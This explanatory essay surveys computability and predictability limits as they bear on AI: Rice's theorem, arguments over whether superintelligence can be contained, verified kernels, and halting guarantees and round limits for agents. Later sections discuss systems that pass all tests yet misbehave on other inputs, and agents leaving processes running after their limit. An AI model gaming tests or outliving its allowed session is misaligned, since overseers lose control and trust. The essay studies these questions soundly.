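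Conrad and Zauner argue that a neural network of simple, identical units that organises itself has already lost its effective programmability, so there is no longer any reason to keep the units simple. Engineers could replace them with parts that respond to everything around them, as proteins do. Zauner sees a serious drawback in this, because existing training methods would no longer work. Those methods adjust each weight according to its effect on the error, which a computer can calculate only from an exact description of what each unit does. Precise, well-documented parts are therefore still useful when people no longer write the rules themselves. Zauner would rely on evolution instead, though he admits that evolving very complex behaviour from scratch may take too long to be practical.

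### Fragile code and forgiving proteins

The last part of the tradeoff is that a short program can stand for an enormous table, so changing one bit of the program may change many rows. For example, changing one instruction in the dot-counting program that sorts dark pictures from light ones could make it count light dots instead of dark ones and reverse most of its answers. Someone could edit the table one row at a time instead, but it is far too large to store.

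Evolution depends on changes that do less damage. In *The geometry of evolution*, Conrad (1990) compares how long a population waits for an improvement that needs one mutation with how long it waits for one that needs two. Suppose each mutation has a one in ten billion chance of occurring. If two mutations are useless or harmful separately and help only together, both must occur at once, and the wait is about ten billion times longer than for a single beneficial mutation. So evolution is fast enough only where a chain of single, tolerable changes leads from one working design to the next.

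Proteins often provide such chains. Many weak bonds hold the folded shape together, and some amino acids can stand in for others with similar properties, so a single substitution may shift the shape only slightly and make the protein a little better or worse at its job. A longer protein can have more spare bonds and absorb more changes. Conrad admits that this redundancy is a disadvantage to the organism, because the structures that evolve most easily use energy less effectively. The principle presents both efficiency and adaptability as rewards for giving up programmability, but by his own account they also trade off against each other.

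Real programs are less fragile than Conrad supposed. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, took 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code between them and randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of the code. On average, 36.8% of these changes left a program still passing all its tests, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. Some changes are harmless because they only reorder steps that can run in either order, such as sorting the left half of a list and sorting the right half.

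A changed program can pass its tests and still behave differently in other ways, although Schulte and colleagues found that thorough test suites made only a limited difference to the result. To try to make use of this tolerance, they planted errors in 11 programs and produced 5,000 variants of each that still passed the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a test that the original failed because of the planted error. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) confirms that software tolerates many random changes and examines which regions of the code tolerate them best.

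Conrad's theory can accommodate these results only if it attributes fragility to compression instead of programmability. People's programs are longer than the shortest possible ones because they include repetition, checks and code that hardly ever runs. Conrad and Zauner say that adding redundancy in the right way makes a program less fragile, and programmers can do this while still following the user's manual.

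Trained networks go much further in this direction. A slight change to one weight usually changes the scores only slightly. Conrad thought evolution needed this kind of gradual response, and training relies on it at every step. The network still runs on a programmable machine, and a random change to the code that multiplies the weights could break the network, but training never changes that code.

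### What it costs to imitate a protein

Conrad and Zauner foresaw this arrangement. They accept that a programmable machine can simulate an adaptable system as long as the random changes affect only the simulated system and not the underlying program, but they object that the simulation takes too much computing. Conrad had conjectured in 1972 that a programmable machine could not simulate a system like the cell at the same speed with the same amount of hardware.

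Conrad's group simulated an artificial brain of "neuromolecular" cells on a conventional computer, evolved it and used it to recognise Chinese characters and diagnose hepatitis. The simulated cells contained only crude stand-ins for molecules, because calculating how real molecules change shape would have taken too long.

How much a computer gives up to be programmable depends on what it has to imitate, as the group's best-known prototype shows. Conrad and Zauner used an enzyme to compute "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. A dose of solution containing magnesium chloride stood for a 1, and a dose without it for a 0. They mixed two doses with the enzyme, waited ten seconds and measured how much ultraviolet light the mixture absorbed. A single cut-off value separated the answers correctly in all 135 trials.

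A computer could imitate this device by simulating its atoms. Suppose a naive simulation tracks all of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 atoms, in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating ten seconds of the enzyme's activity would take 10^16 steps, so a processor that handled 100 trillion pairs a second would need about 160 years. Better methods ignore most of the distant pairs, but they would still require an enormous amount of computation. Yet a handful of transistors can compute "exclusive or" in less than a billionth of a second. Conrad and Zauner knew that such a simple function could not demonstrate any advantage over digital machines, and chose it as a first step.

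Conrad distinguished between reproducing a system's inner workings and reproducing only its outputs. His principle is strongest for the inner workings, but users usually want the outputs. In 2003 he and Zauner wrote that no existing program could tell chairs from other objects, because chairs vary too much. Trained digital networks now do this routinely without simulating the brain's proteins.

Another of their examples has held up better, though not entirely. They imagined asking whether a protein with a given sequence of amino acids would dissolve in water. A physical calculation from first principles was out of reach, but an automated laboratory could make the protein and test it. Such a test is still often the surest method. But part of the difficulty was predicting how the protein would fold, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a digital neural network, predicted the shapes of many proteins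 accurately. It learned from examples of known proteins, without simulating each fold atom by atom.

For a large class of useful tasks, then, digital machines have turned out to be adaptable with the resources available, though the amount they need may be large. Conrad's principle could still hold for energy, which engineers can measure on real chips much more easily than they can count unused interactions.

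### Measuring programmability

Conrad treated programmability as a matter of degree but gave no scale for it. Zenil (2012) proposes one in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*. He wants a definition of computation that covers both natural and electronic systems without requiring anyone to identify their internal states or symbols, and he calls this "nature-like computation". More broadly, nature-like computing means using the dynamics of a physical, chemical or living system directly, as Conrad hoped to do with enzymes, instead of making the system imitate logic.

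Turing proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers to questions. In Zenil's test, inputs replace the questions and a file-compression program replaces the human judge. Compression shortens a record by finding regularities, so a repetitive record shrinks a lot and a random-looking one hardly at all. The experimenter runs the system on a series of inputs, compresses the record of each run and adds up the differences in compressed length between consecutive runs. The experimenter then divides the total by the running time and the number of comparisons to get an average.

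If three runs of 100 steps compress to 400, 460 and 430 bytes, the differences between consecutive runs are 60 and 30. Dividing their sum, 90, by 100 steps and two comparisons gives 0.45. The experimenter repeats this for longer runs and fits a curve. The slope of the curve is the system's programmability. A system scores high if changing the input makes an increasing difference to its kind of behaviour as runs get longer.

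*What is Nature-like Computation?* (Zenil, 2012) applies the idea to elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells. At every step, a fixed rule recolours each cell based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Rule 255 turns every cell black whatever the starting row, so it scores zero. Rule 110 scores high because patterns in the starting cells travel along the row and interact. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. Rules 122 and 89 also rank high, as does the Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid.

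Zenil also ranks everyday objects, by argument rather than measurement. General-purpose computers and human brains rank highest, lamps close to zero and rocks at zero. Calculators fall in between, and whether they count as computers depends on where the observer draws the line. Elsewhere he calls a calculator highly programmable, since its output depends entirely on the keys the user presses.

Rule 30's low score shows a limitation of the test. The rule produces a random-looking pattern from almost any starting row. These patterns differ in detail but all compress about equally badly, so the test detects almost no response to the input and places rule 30 close to rule 0, which leaves the row blank. Zenil accepts that very different behaviours can have the same compressed length, and that a programmable system could look random to anyone without the key to its code. He replies that longer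 runs and better compression would eventually reveal such differences, but no experimenter can know in advance how long to wait.

Zenil and Conrad differ more deeply over what makes a system programmable. The brain is near the top of Zenil's scale, while Conrad considers it a prime example of a system that gave up programmability for other advantages. Zenil calls a system programmable if anyone can change what it does, no matter how. A sheepdog easily meets that condition. Conrad also requires a finite manual from which the user can work out how to get a particular result. The trained sorter of cats and dogs responds to every new picture, but its owner has no manual for working out which weights to change so that it also recognises foxes.

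## Questions about programs that no general method can answer

The finite manual that Michael Conrad required of a programmable machine describes what each instruction does, but not always what a whole program will do, even if the program fits on a page and leaves nothing unspecified. Take a program that tries one set of positive whole numbers after another and stops if it finds four fifth powers that add up to a fifth power. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that there are none, which would mean that the program runs forever. In 1966 two mathematicians with a computer found that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5, so it stops. A similar program stops if it finds two cubes that add up to a cube, two fourth powers that add up to a fourth power, and so on for all higher powers. Pierre de Fermat asserted around 1637 that no such numbers exist, which would mean that this program runs forever,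 but mathematicians didn't prove it until the 1990s.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

No program can take the text of any program, together with an input, and always report correctly whether that program will halt on that input. Suppose that a program H could do this. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that it halts, D loops forever. If H reports that it runs forever, D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports, so H is wrong about D and no such program can exist.

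Textbooks usually credit this result to a paper that Turing submitted in 1936. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) lists many such attributions and examines whether they are right. Turing's paper deals with machines meant to print digits forever, and he proved that no machine can tell, for every other machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure can answer all of them correctly. A single question, such as one about a particular program and input, is never undecidable in this sense, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct procedure for it, though it may take centuries to find out which.

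The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules but an endless tape to write on. A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. Without outside input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^M steps, and a deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state will loop forever. A larger computer could therefore determine whether the machine ever stops by simulating it for 2^M steps. But even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

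### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result: every non-trivial property of what programs compute (the outputs they give for their inputs) is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

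Consider the property "never outputs a harmful instruction", and suppose that a company sold a checker that could decide it for every program. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P halts on an input x could use the checker like this:

1. Write a new program, Q, which ignores its own input and runs P on x, discarding anything that P prints.
2. Add a last line to Q that prints instructions for making nerve gas.
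3. Give the text of Q to the checker, without ever running Q.

Q reaches its last line only if P halts on x. If the checker reports that Q is harmful, then P halts on x, and if it reports that Q is harmless, then P runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it can't exist.

For other properties, only the last part of Q changes. To use a checker for "adds two numbers correctly", Q would run P on x and then add its own two inputs. If P never finishes, Q never outputs anything, so it doesn't add. In general, Q should end by running a program that differs from a program with no output in whether it has the property. Such a program always exists because the property is non-trivial.

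A checker can avoid the theorem's limit if it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It might approve only programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. It would then never approve a harmful program, but its usefulness would depend on how many harmless programs it rejected.

### Superintelligence as an arbitrary program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. They imagine a control procedure that takes the machine's program and the state of the world, determines whether running the program would harm people, and allows only harmless programs to run. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and harms people if that machine halts. Since no procedure can decide for every such program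 whether it will harm people, they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

This result is about all programs together, whereas a superintelligence would be one program. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program that a universal computer can run, on any input, and must have at least one operation that harms people. They add that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is also a non-trivial property. But people seldom judge a machine's ability from its code, and they needed no general decision procedure to see that a chess program had beaten the world champion.

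The Max Planck Society publicized the theorem in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected to this reading. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Rice's theorem applies to the class of programs that contains this one, but anyone can predict what this one does. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also rejects the bridging assumption, since engineers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do, usually for a reason.

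*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which Zenil co-wrote in 2026, has a similar gap in its argument. It argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The theorems show only that any given method of prediction will fail on some programs in an expressive language. Most programming languages are expressive in this sense, yet people write predictable programs in them every day.

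Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods exist, but say that even the best would leave a small chance of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a method that has to judge any program it receives, but designers can do better when they write a program with a proof in mind.

### A proof about one program

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel, 8,700 lines of C code, behaves exactly as specified. They also proved that every call to the kernel finishes rather than looping forever, which answers the halting question for one real program.

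The simplest proofs of this kind show that a program must run out of work. The dot-counting program that sorts dark pictures from light ones visits 50,176 dots, one at a time, and never goes back, so it has to stop. The proof for the kernel was much harder. Klein and colleagues needed more than 150 invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must still be true after every call, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. People had to find the invariants and guide the proofs, while a computer checked each step. The whole proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. Students and engineers who used the kernel had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144.

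The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. Small defects have turned up in the unverified parts, such as the code that starts the machine. The guarantee also depends on conditions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, including that the hardware works as described and that a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code are correct. A cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory could make the kernel misbehave without contradicting the proof. Klein and colleagues admit that the proof also does not show that the specification describes what users want.

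Such proofs are getting easier to produce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but they didn't have to read it because an ordinary program, the proof checker Rocq, checked every step. Their theorem covers what the system must never do, such as printing the wrong answer to a command. Unlike the seL4 proof, it doesn't establish that the kernel will always finish what it starts. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes another system built around a language model, which proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

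The xv6 proof also weakens the bridging assumption about superintelligence. Kernels run other people's programs, including programs that nobody has checked. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no program a user starts can corrupt the kernel's memory. They showed that the program has no way of reaching that memory, which did not require predicting what the program would do. So a machine can run arbitrary programs and still have limits that people can prove. In the construction of Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmful step runs only once the arbitrary program finishes. If an engineer removes that step, the question of harm no longer depends on whether the arbitrary program halts.

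Protecting memory is much easier than protecting people, because engineers can specify exactly which memory cells belong to the kernel, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harm. A superintelligence could also do harm through a screen that it has permission to use.

### Machines that are sure to halt

The Brazilian computer scientists Melo, Máximo and colleagues, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, first circulated in 2024), agree that the impossibility applies to methods that must work for arbitrary systems. Their argument concerns inner alignment (whether an AI system really pursues the objective its developers gave it), not outer alignment (whether the developers chose the right objective). They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes any input and the system's output and returns "true" or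 "false". By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every AI system whether the judge would return "true" for all its outputs. As an illustration, they describe a system that contains a copy of such a checking program, runs it on the system's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicted.

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems out of parts with proven properties and make sure that the result always halts, rather than try to verify arbitrary systems after the fact. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and have the judge examine each output. It takes far less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any that it rejects with an approved stock reply. This works for any system that halts, as long as the judge halts too. They say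 the main difficulty is writing the judge.

Guaranteeing that a program halts does not make its alignment decidable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. Suppose a new program reads a number n and runs the same program P on input x for n steps. If P has finished by then, the new program prints the nerve-gas instructions; otherwise it prints "not yet". It halts on every input, but it prints the instructions for some n if and only if P halts on x, so no general method can decide whether such programs are harmless. To make exhaustive checking possible, the designer must also limit the size of the input or the running time in advance.

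### Undecidable and infeasible

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have such limits. They work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. It can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and its operator can limit the length of its replies. The question "Does any input make this model give a harmful reply?" is therefore decidable if someone has defined "harmful". Chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random, but a checker could treat the random numbers as additional input.

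The trouble is the number of inputs. Suppose that the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts 100,000 of them at a time. Each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so the number of possible inputs of full length is

(10^5)^100,000 = 10^500,000

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10^20 inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^118 inputs. Testing every possible input becomes unmanageable even at very short lengths. A data centre that tested a million inputs a second would need under three hours to test every input of two tokens, about 32 years for three tokens, and more than three million years for four.

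The question is therefore decidable for a model used in this way, but exhaustive checking is infeasible. Melo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that designers aim for limits like 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a million-bit memory. With a limit of 2^80 possible inputs, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could accept at most four tokens.

Infeasibility leaves more room for ingenuity than undecidability does, because another method may succeed where trying every input is impractical. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that should output the probability that a picture shows a cat, but might output any number. If the network's last step squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, a single argument proves that the output is in that range for every possible picture. Proving that the probability is also *right* would require a formula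 for what counts as a cat, which nobody has.

For some solvable problems, no one has found a shortcut. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Every position has a correct move, and a program could in principle find it by working backwards from the end of the game, but no computer could finish the calculation.

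### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita thinks restricting AI systems to finite machines also fails for a deeper reason. The argument, explicitly directed at Melo and colleagues, relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about statements that may be true of some finite structures and false of others.

The structure can be a finite grid in which each row stands for one moment in the run of a program P and each column for one cell of memory. A logical statement can require that the top row shows P's starting state, that each later row follows from the one above it by P's rules, and that some row shows P halting. Some finite grid meets these requirements exactly when P halts. For example, if P halts after a million steps, a grid with about a million rows meets them. A method that could tell, for every such statement, whether some finite grid satisfies it would therefore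 solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a checker can certify a system on one hardware configuration, but that no general method can certify systems for all finite configurations at once. On this view, an AI system that rewrites itself would need to be certified for all of them, because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next.

The result is mathematically sound, but it depends on the hardware having no size limit. Only finitely many configurations have up to 10^30 bits of memory, which is far more than all the computers on Earth have, and nobody needs a guarantee for anything larger. A method that checked these configurations one by one would eventually finish, so the obstacle is again the number of cases.

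Gumbau Mezquita also derives a limit for a single finite machine. For the hardest specifications, the work of checking the machine is likely to grow exponentially with its size. If so, no checker can be fast, approve every safe system and never approve an unsafe one. Klein and colleagues faced a similar limit in the seL4 project, so they made 54 changes to the C code just to make the proof easier.

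Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. No general method can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate. This goes too far, because people can prove things about particular changes. When Klein and colleagues added a call to seL4 that combined several existing ones, writing it took a day and updating the proof took less than a person-week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but interfered with many invariants, and the new proofs took about a person-year. An AI system could keep changing indefinitely if it installed each new version of itself only with a proof that the version was safe. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such arrangements would block some safe actions whose proofs are too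 complex. They would, and the loss might be large, but developers could accept it.

The paper's case against using one AI system to supervise another has a similar weakness, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some of what the system does, while an equally capable one will be just as hard to verify. But Rocq could check the 1.6 million lines about xv6 that AI agents wrote, even though it could not have come up with them itself.

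Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is stronger. For any finite set of tests, there is a system that passes all of them and misbehaves on every other input. It stores a good answer for each tested input and gives a bad answer to everything else. Such a system could pass a growing series of tests at every stage of its development and never be safe. The paper accepts that whether any real system behaves like this is an empirical question.

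### Agents with memory and tools

An AI agent is typically a language model running in a loop. The model can output a command, such as running a program or saving a note, and the result becomes part of its next input. Melo and colleagues point out that this can undo the guarantee of halting, because the loop may continue forever even though each round ends. Some developers extend the loop on purpose. One technique for getting better answers suppresses the marker that would end the model's reasoning and inserts the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

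An agent that can write to a disk has the ingredients of a Turing machine, because the model supplies the rules and the disk serves as the tape. An agent that can write and run ordinary programs has an even simpler way to carry out any computation. Suppose it is told to send an e-mail if a certain mathematical search succeeds. Anyone who wanted to predict whether it will ever send the e-mail would have to solve the mathematical problem.

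Even this case is finite on a real disk, but a one-terabyte disk has 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. Limiting the loop is much more practical. If an agent is allowed at most 1,000 rounds and 10,000 tokens in each, and every command it runs has a time limit, it will stop after at most ten million tokens, whatever its task.

Melo and colleagues suggest a counter of this kind. They also propose giving the system an objective with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward. The penalty works only if the system really pursues that objective, and ensuring that it does is the inner alignment problem again. A counter outside the model works regardless of what the model pursues, but it ensures only that the agent stops. Melo and colleagues accept that a system that is sure to halt may still be misaligned.

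The limit must also cover everything the agent starts. An agent that has used up its 1,000 rounds may have left a program running on a rented server, or scheduled one to start every night. Melo and colleagues recall the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to make it stop. Dismissing the apprentice would not have stopped the broom. On the agent's own machine, the operating system can shut down every program the agent has launched, but it can't do so on someone else's machines.

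## Deterministic machines that cannot be forecast

An agent that is sure to stop after 1,000 rounds may still do something in round 999 that nobody foresaw. Running the agent would reveal what it does, so the question is decidable. But two obstacles other than undecidability can prevent a forecast, even when each step follows from the last by a fixed rule. One is chaos, which magnifies small errors in what people know about the starting state. The other is computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find a process's outcome by any route much shorter than running it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) treats these as separate kinds of unpredictability, since computational irreducibility would remain even if people knew the starting state perfectly.

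### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A simple rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), and is then applied again to each result. Starting from 0.3, the first three results are 0.840, 0.538 and 0.994. Starting from 0.301, they are 0.842, 0.533 and 0.996. After eight steps, the two results are 0.448 and 0.719. A small gap roughly doubles at each step on average, so the initial gap of 0.001 should grow to about 0.256 in eight steps, which is close to the actual gap of 0.271.

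The substitution x = sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, shows where the doubling comes from. Each step doubles θ and drops any whole number. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and removes the first, so 0.1011001… becomes 0.011001… and then 0.11001…. Someone who has measured the first 50 binary digits of θ loses one of them at every step. After 50 steps none are left, and the value depends entirely on digits that were too small to measure at the start.

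The average growth rate of small errors is called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. A starting error ε grows to about εe^(λt) after t steps, so a forecast stays within a tolerance δ for a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

For this map λ is ln 2, or about 0.693. With a starting error of 2^−50 and a tolerance of 1, which is the whole range of x, the horizon is 50 steps. With a tolerance of 0.1 it is just under 47. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy, so an instrument a thousand times more accurate adds about ten steps. Doubling the horizon to 100 steps would require an instrument about 10^15 times more accurate.

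Someone who knows the starting point exactly may not have this problem. If θ starts at 1/7, it goes to 2/7, then 4/7, then back to 1/7, so anyone can work out that it will be 2/7 after a million steps. A digital computer holds its state in exact symbols, which an engineer can copy, so chaos alone can't stop someone with a copy of the machine and its inputs from reproducing what it does. Chaos is a greater obstacle with analog machines, because nobody can measure a voltage exactly. It is also a greater obstacle with digital machines that respond to the outside world, such as a computer running a share-trading program, because an engineer can't copy the market along with the program.

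### Rules with and without shortcuts

Elementary cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells on which Zenil tried his programmability test, involve no measurement error. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, and otherwise copies its left neighbour.

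Starting from one black cell, Rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with the odd numbers in black. These numbers are the binomial coefficients, and a nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas gives a quick way to tell which are odd. The kth number in row n, counting from zero, is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. At step 1,000, the cell 24 places left of the centre corresponds to n = 1,000 and k = 488:

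1,000 = 1111101000
488 = 0111101000

Every 1 in the lower line has a 1 above it, so the cell is black. For the cell 22 places left of the centre, k is 489, which ends in 1 in binary, while 1,000 ends in 0, so that cell is white. Comparing ten binary digits gives a cell's colour without simulating about a million cells.

Nobody has found anything similar for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has studied it since the 1980s, and in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) he offered $30,000 for answers to three questions: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n operations. Running the rule directly takes about n² operations. Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible,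 but has no proof. He found no regularity with statistical tests or compression, and could not train a neural network to predict the column. With 1 for black and 0 for white, and p, q and r for the three cells from left to right, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the qr term this would be Rule 150, which does have a shortcut.

Some of Rule 30's pattern is easier to predict. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) studies the diagonals parallel to its right-hand edge. The outermost diagonal is all black, the next alternates, and the eighth repeats every 32 steps, so any cell on the eighth can be worked out from three binomial coefficients. But Nersissian proves that diagonals further in have repeating patterns that get longer without limit, and notes that a formula may be quick to use but slow to find. The centre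 column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so these formulas don't provide a shortcut for it.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column in Rule 30 ever settles on a single colour if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. This isn't true of Rule 90, where a white cell between two black ones stays white forever if the rest of the row is white. As of September 2026, it was still unknown whether the centre column of Rule 30 eventually settles into a longer repeating pattern.

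Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can run any program, given a suitable starting row. Some physicists treat this as proof that Rule 110 is irreducible. Zwirn (2023) disagrees in *Explaining Emergence*. He uses a stricter definition, under which a system is irreducible only if every method of computing its nth state must pass through something close to all the earlier states. He writes that nobody has rigorously shown this for Rule 110.

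Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no shortcut can greatly speed up every task of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Some problems require a minimum number of steps, and a universal machine can run nearly the fastest program for each of them, so a large general shortcut would solve some problems in fewer steps than the minimum. But the same machine can run a program that works through Rule 90 one cell at a time, and Lucas's theorem shortens that task enormously. A machine's ability to run any program therefore shows only that some tasks have no great shortcut, and a particular task may still have one. Wolfram makes the same point about starting rows.

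Irreducibility also concerns an endless series of questions rather than a single one. Anyone can look up the billionth cell of Rule 30's centre column, for example, because people have already computed it. A faster computer can also run a copy of a process ahead of the original, which gives a forecast sooner but takes no less computation.

A run of Rule 30 can contain functions that nobody programmed. Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026), in *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, put variables in some of the starting cells, so that each later cell represents a logical function of those variables. A single run produces all 2^32 functions of five variables, and Castronuovo and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for any number of variables. A user doesn't have to design the function they want, but still has to find the cell that holds it. With 2^32 functions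 to distinguish, a typical cell's address needs about 32 binary digits, which is as many as it takes to write out the function's truth table.

### Forecasts that leave out the details

A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^25 molecules. *Prediction* (2010) points out that each molecule's path is chaotic and becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer can still predict a room's temperature, because temperature depends on the molecules' average energy and not on any one molecule's path.

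Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, divided the cells of cellular automata into blocks, gave each block a single value and searched for a new rule that would govern the blocks. For every starting row, running the original automaton and then simplifying the result had to give the same picture as simplifying the starting row and then running the new rule.

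Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black too. A stretch of nine black blocks therefore shrinks to seven, five, three, one and then none. Each step of Rule 128 covers three steps of Rule 146, so the stretch can be predicted to disappear after 15 steps of Rule 146 without working out the disorder around it.

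Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. This does not make all 240 predictable, because the coarse rule can be as hard to predict as the original. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. They count Rule 110 as irreducible because it can run any program, but the simple description they found for it is trivial. It relies on the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appearing after the starting row. They found no coarse description for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

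Even Rule 30 allows a statistical forecast. In its centre column, 500,768 of the first million cells are black, as are 500,025,038 of the first billion. Nobody has proved that the proportions of black and white cells will stay nearly equal, but very likely between 49% and 51% of the next million cells are black.

Whether such a forecast is useful depends on what the user needs to know. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month with an AI agent that gets an average of one in 1,000 wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the shop can expect about ten a month, and usually between four and 16. The shop can use this estimate to set a budget, but a customer can't use it to find out whether the next refund will be right. Similarly, trends in average test scores can help people forecast AI progress without predicting any single answer.

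An average is much less useful if a single mistake could erase all the shop's records. Rare failures are also hard to measure. Three million independent trials without a failure would show, with about 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below one in a million.

In such a case, the user needs to know what the machine will never do, so the trivial description of Rule 110 looks more useful. If the sequence white, black, white, black, white would set off a bomb, the user would care more about its absence than about anything else in the pattern. The proofs about operating-system kernels give this kind of guarantee. Irreducibility does not rule out such guarantees, but someone has to find a property that matters to the user and can be proved.

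### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

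In practice, a language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

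The differences came from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first, then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

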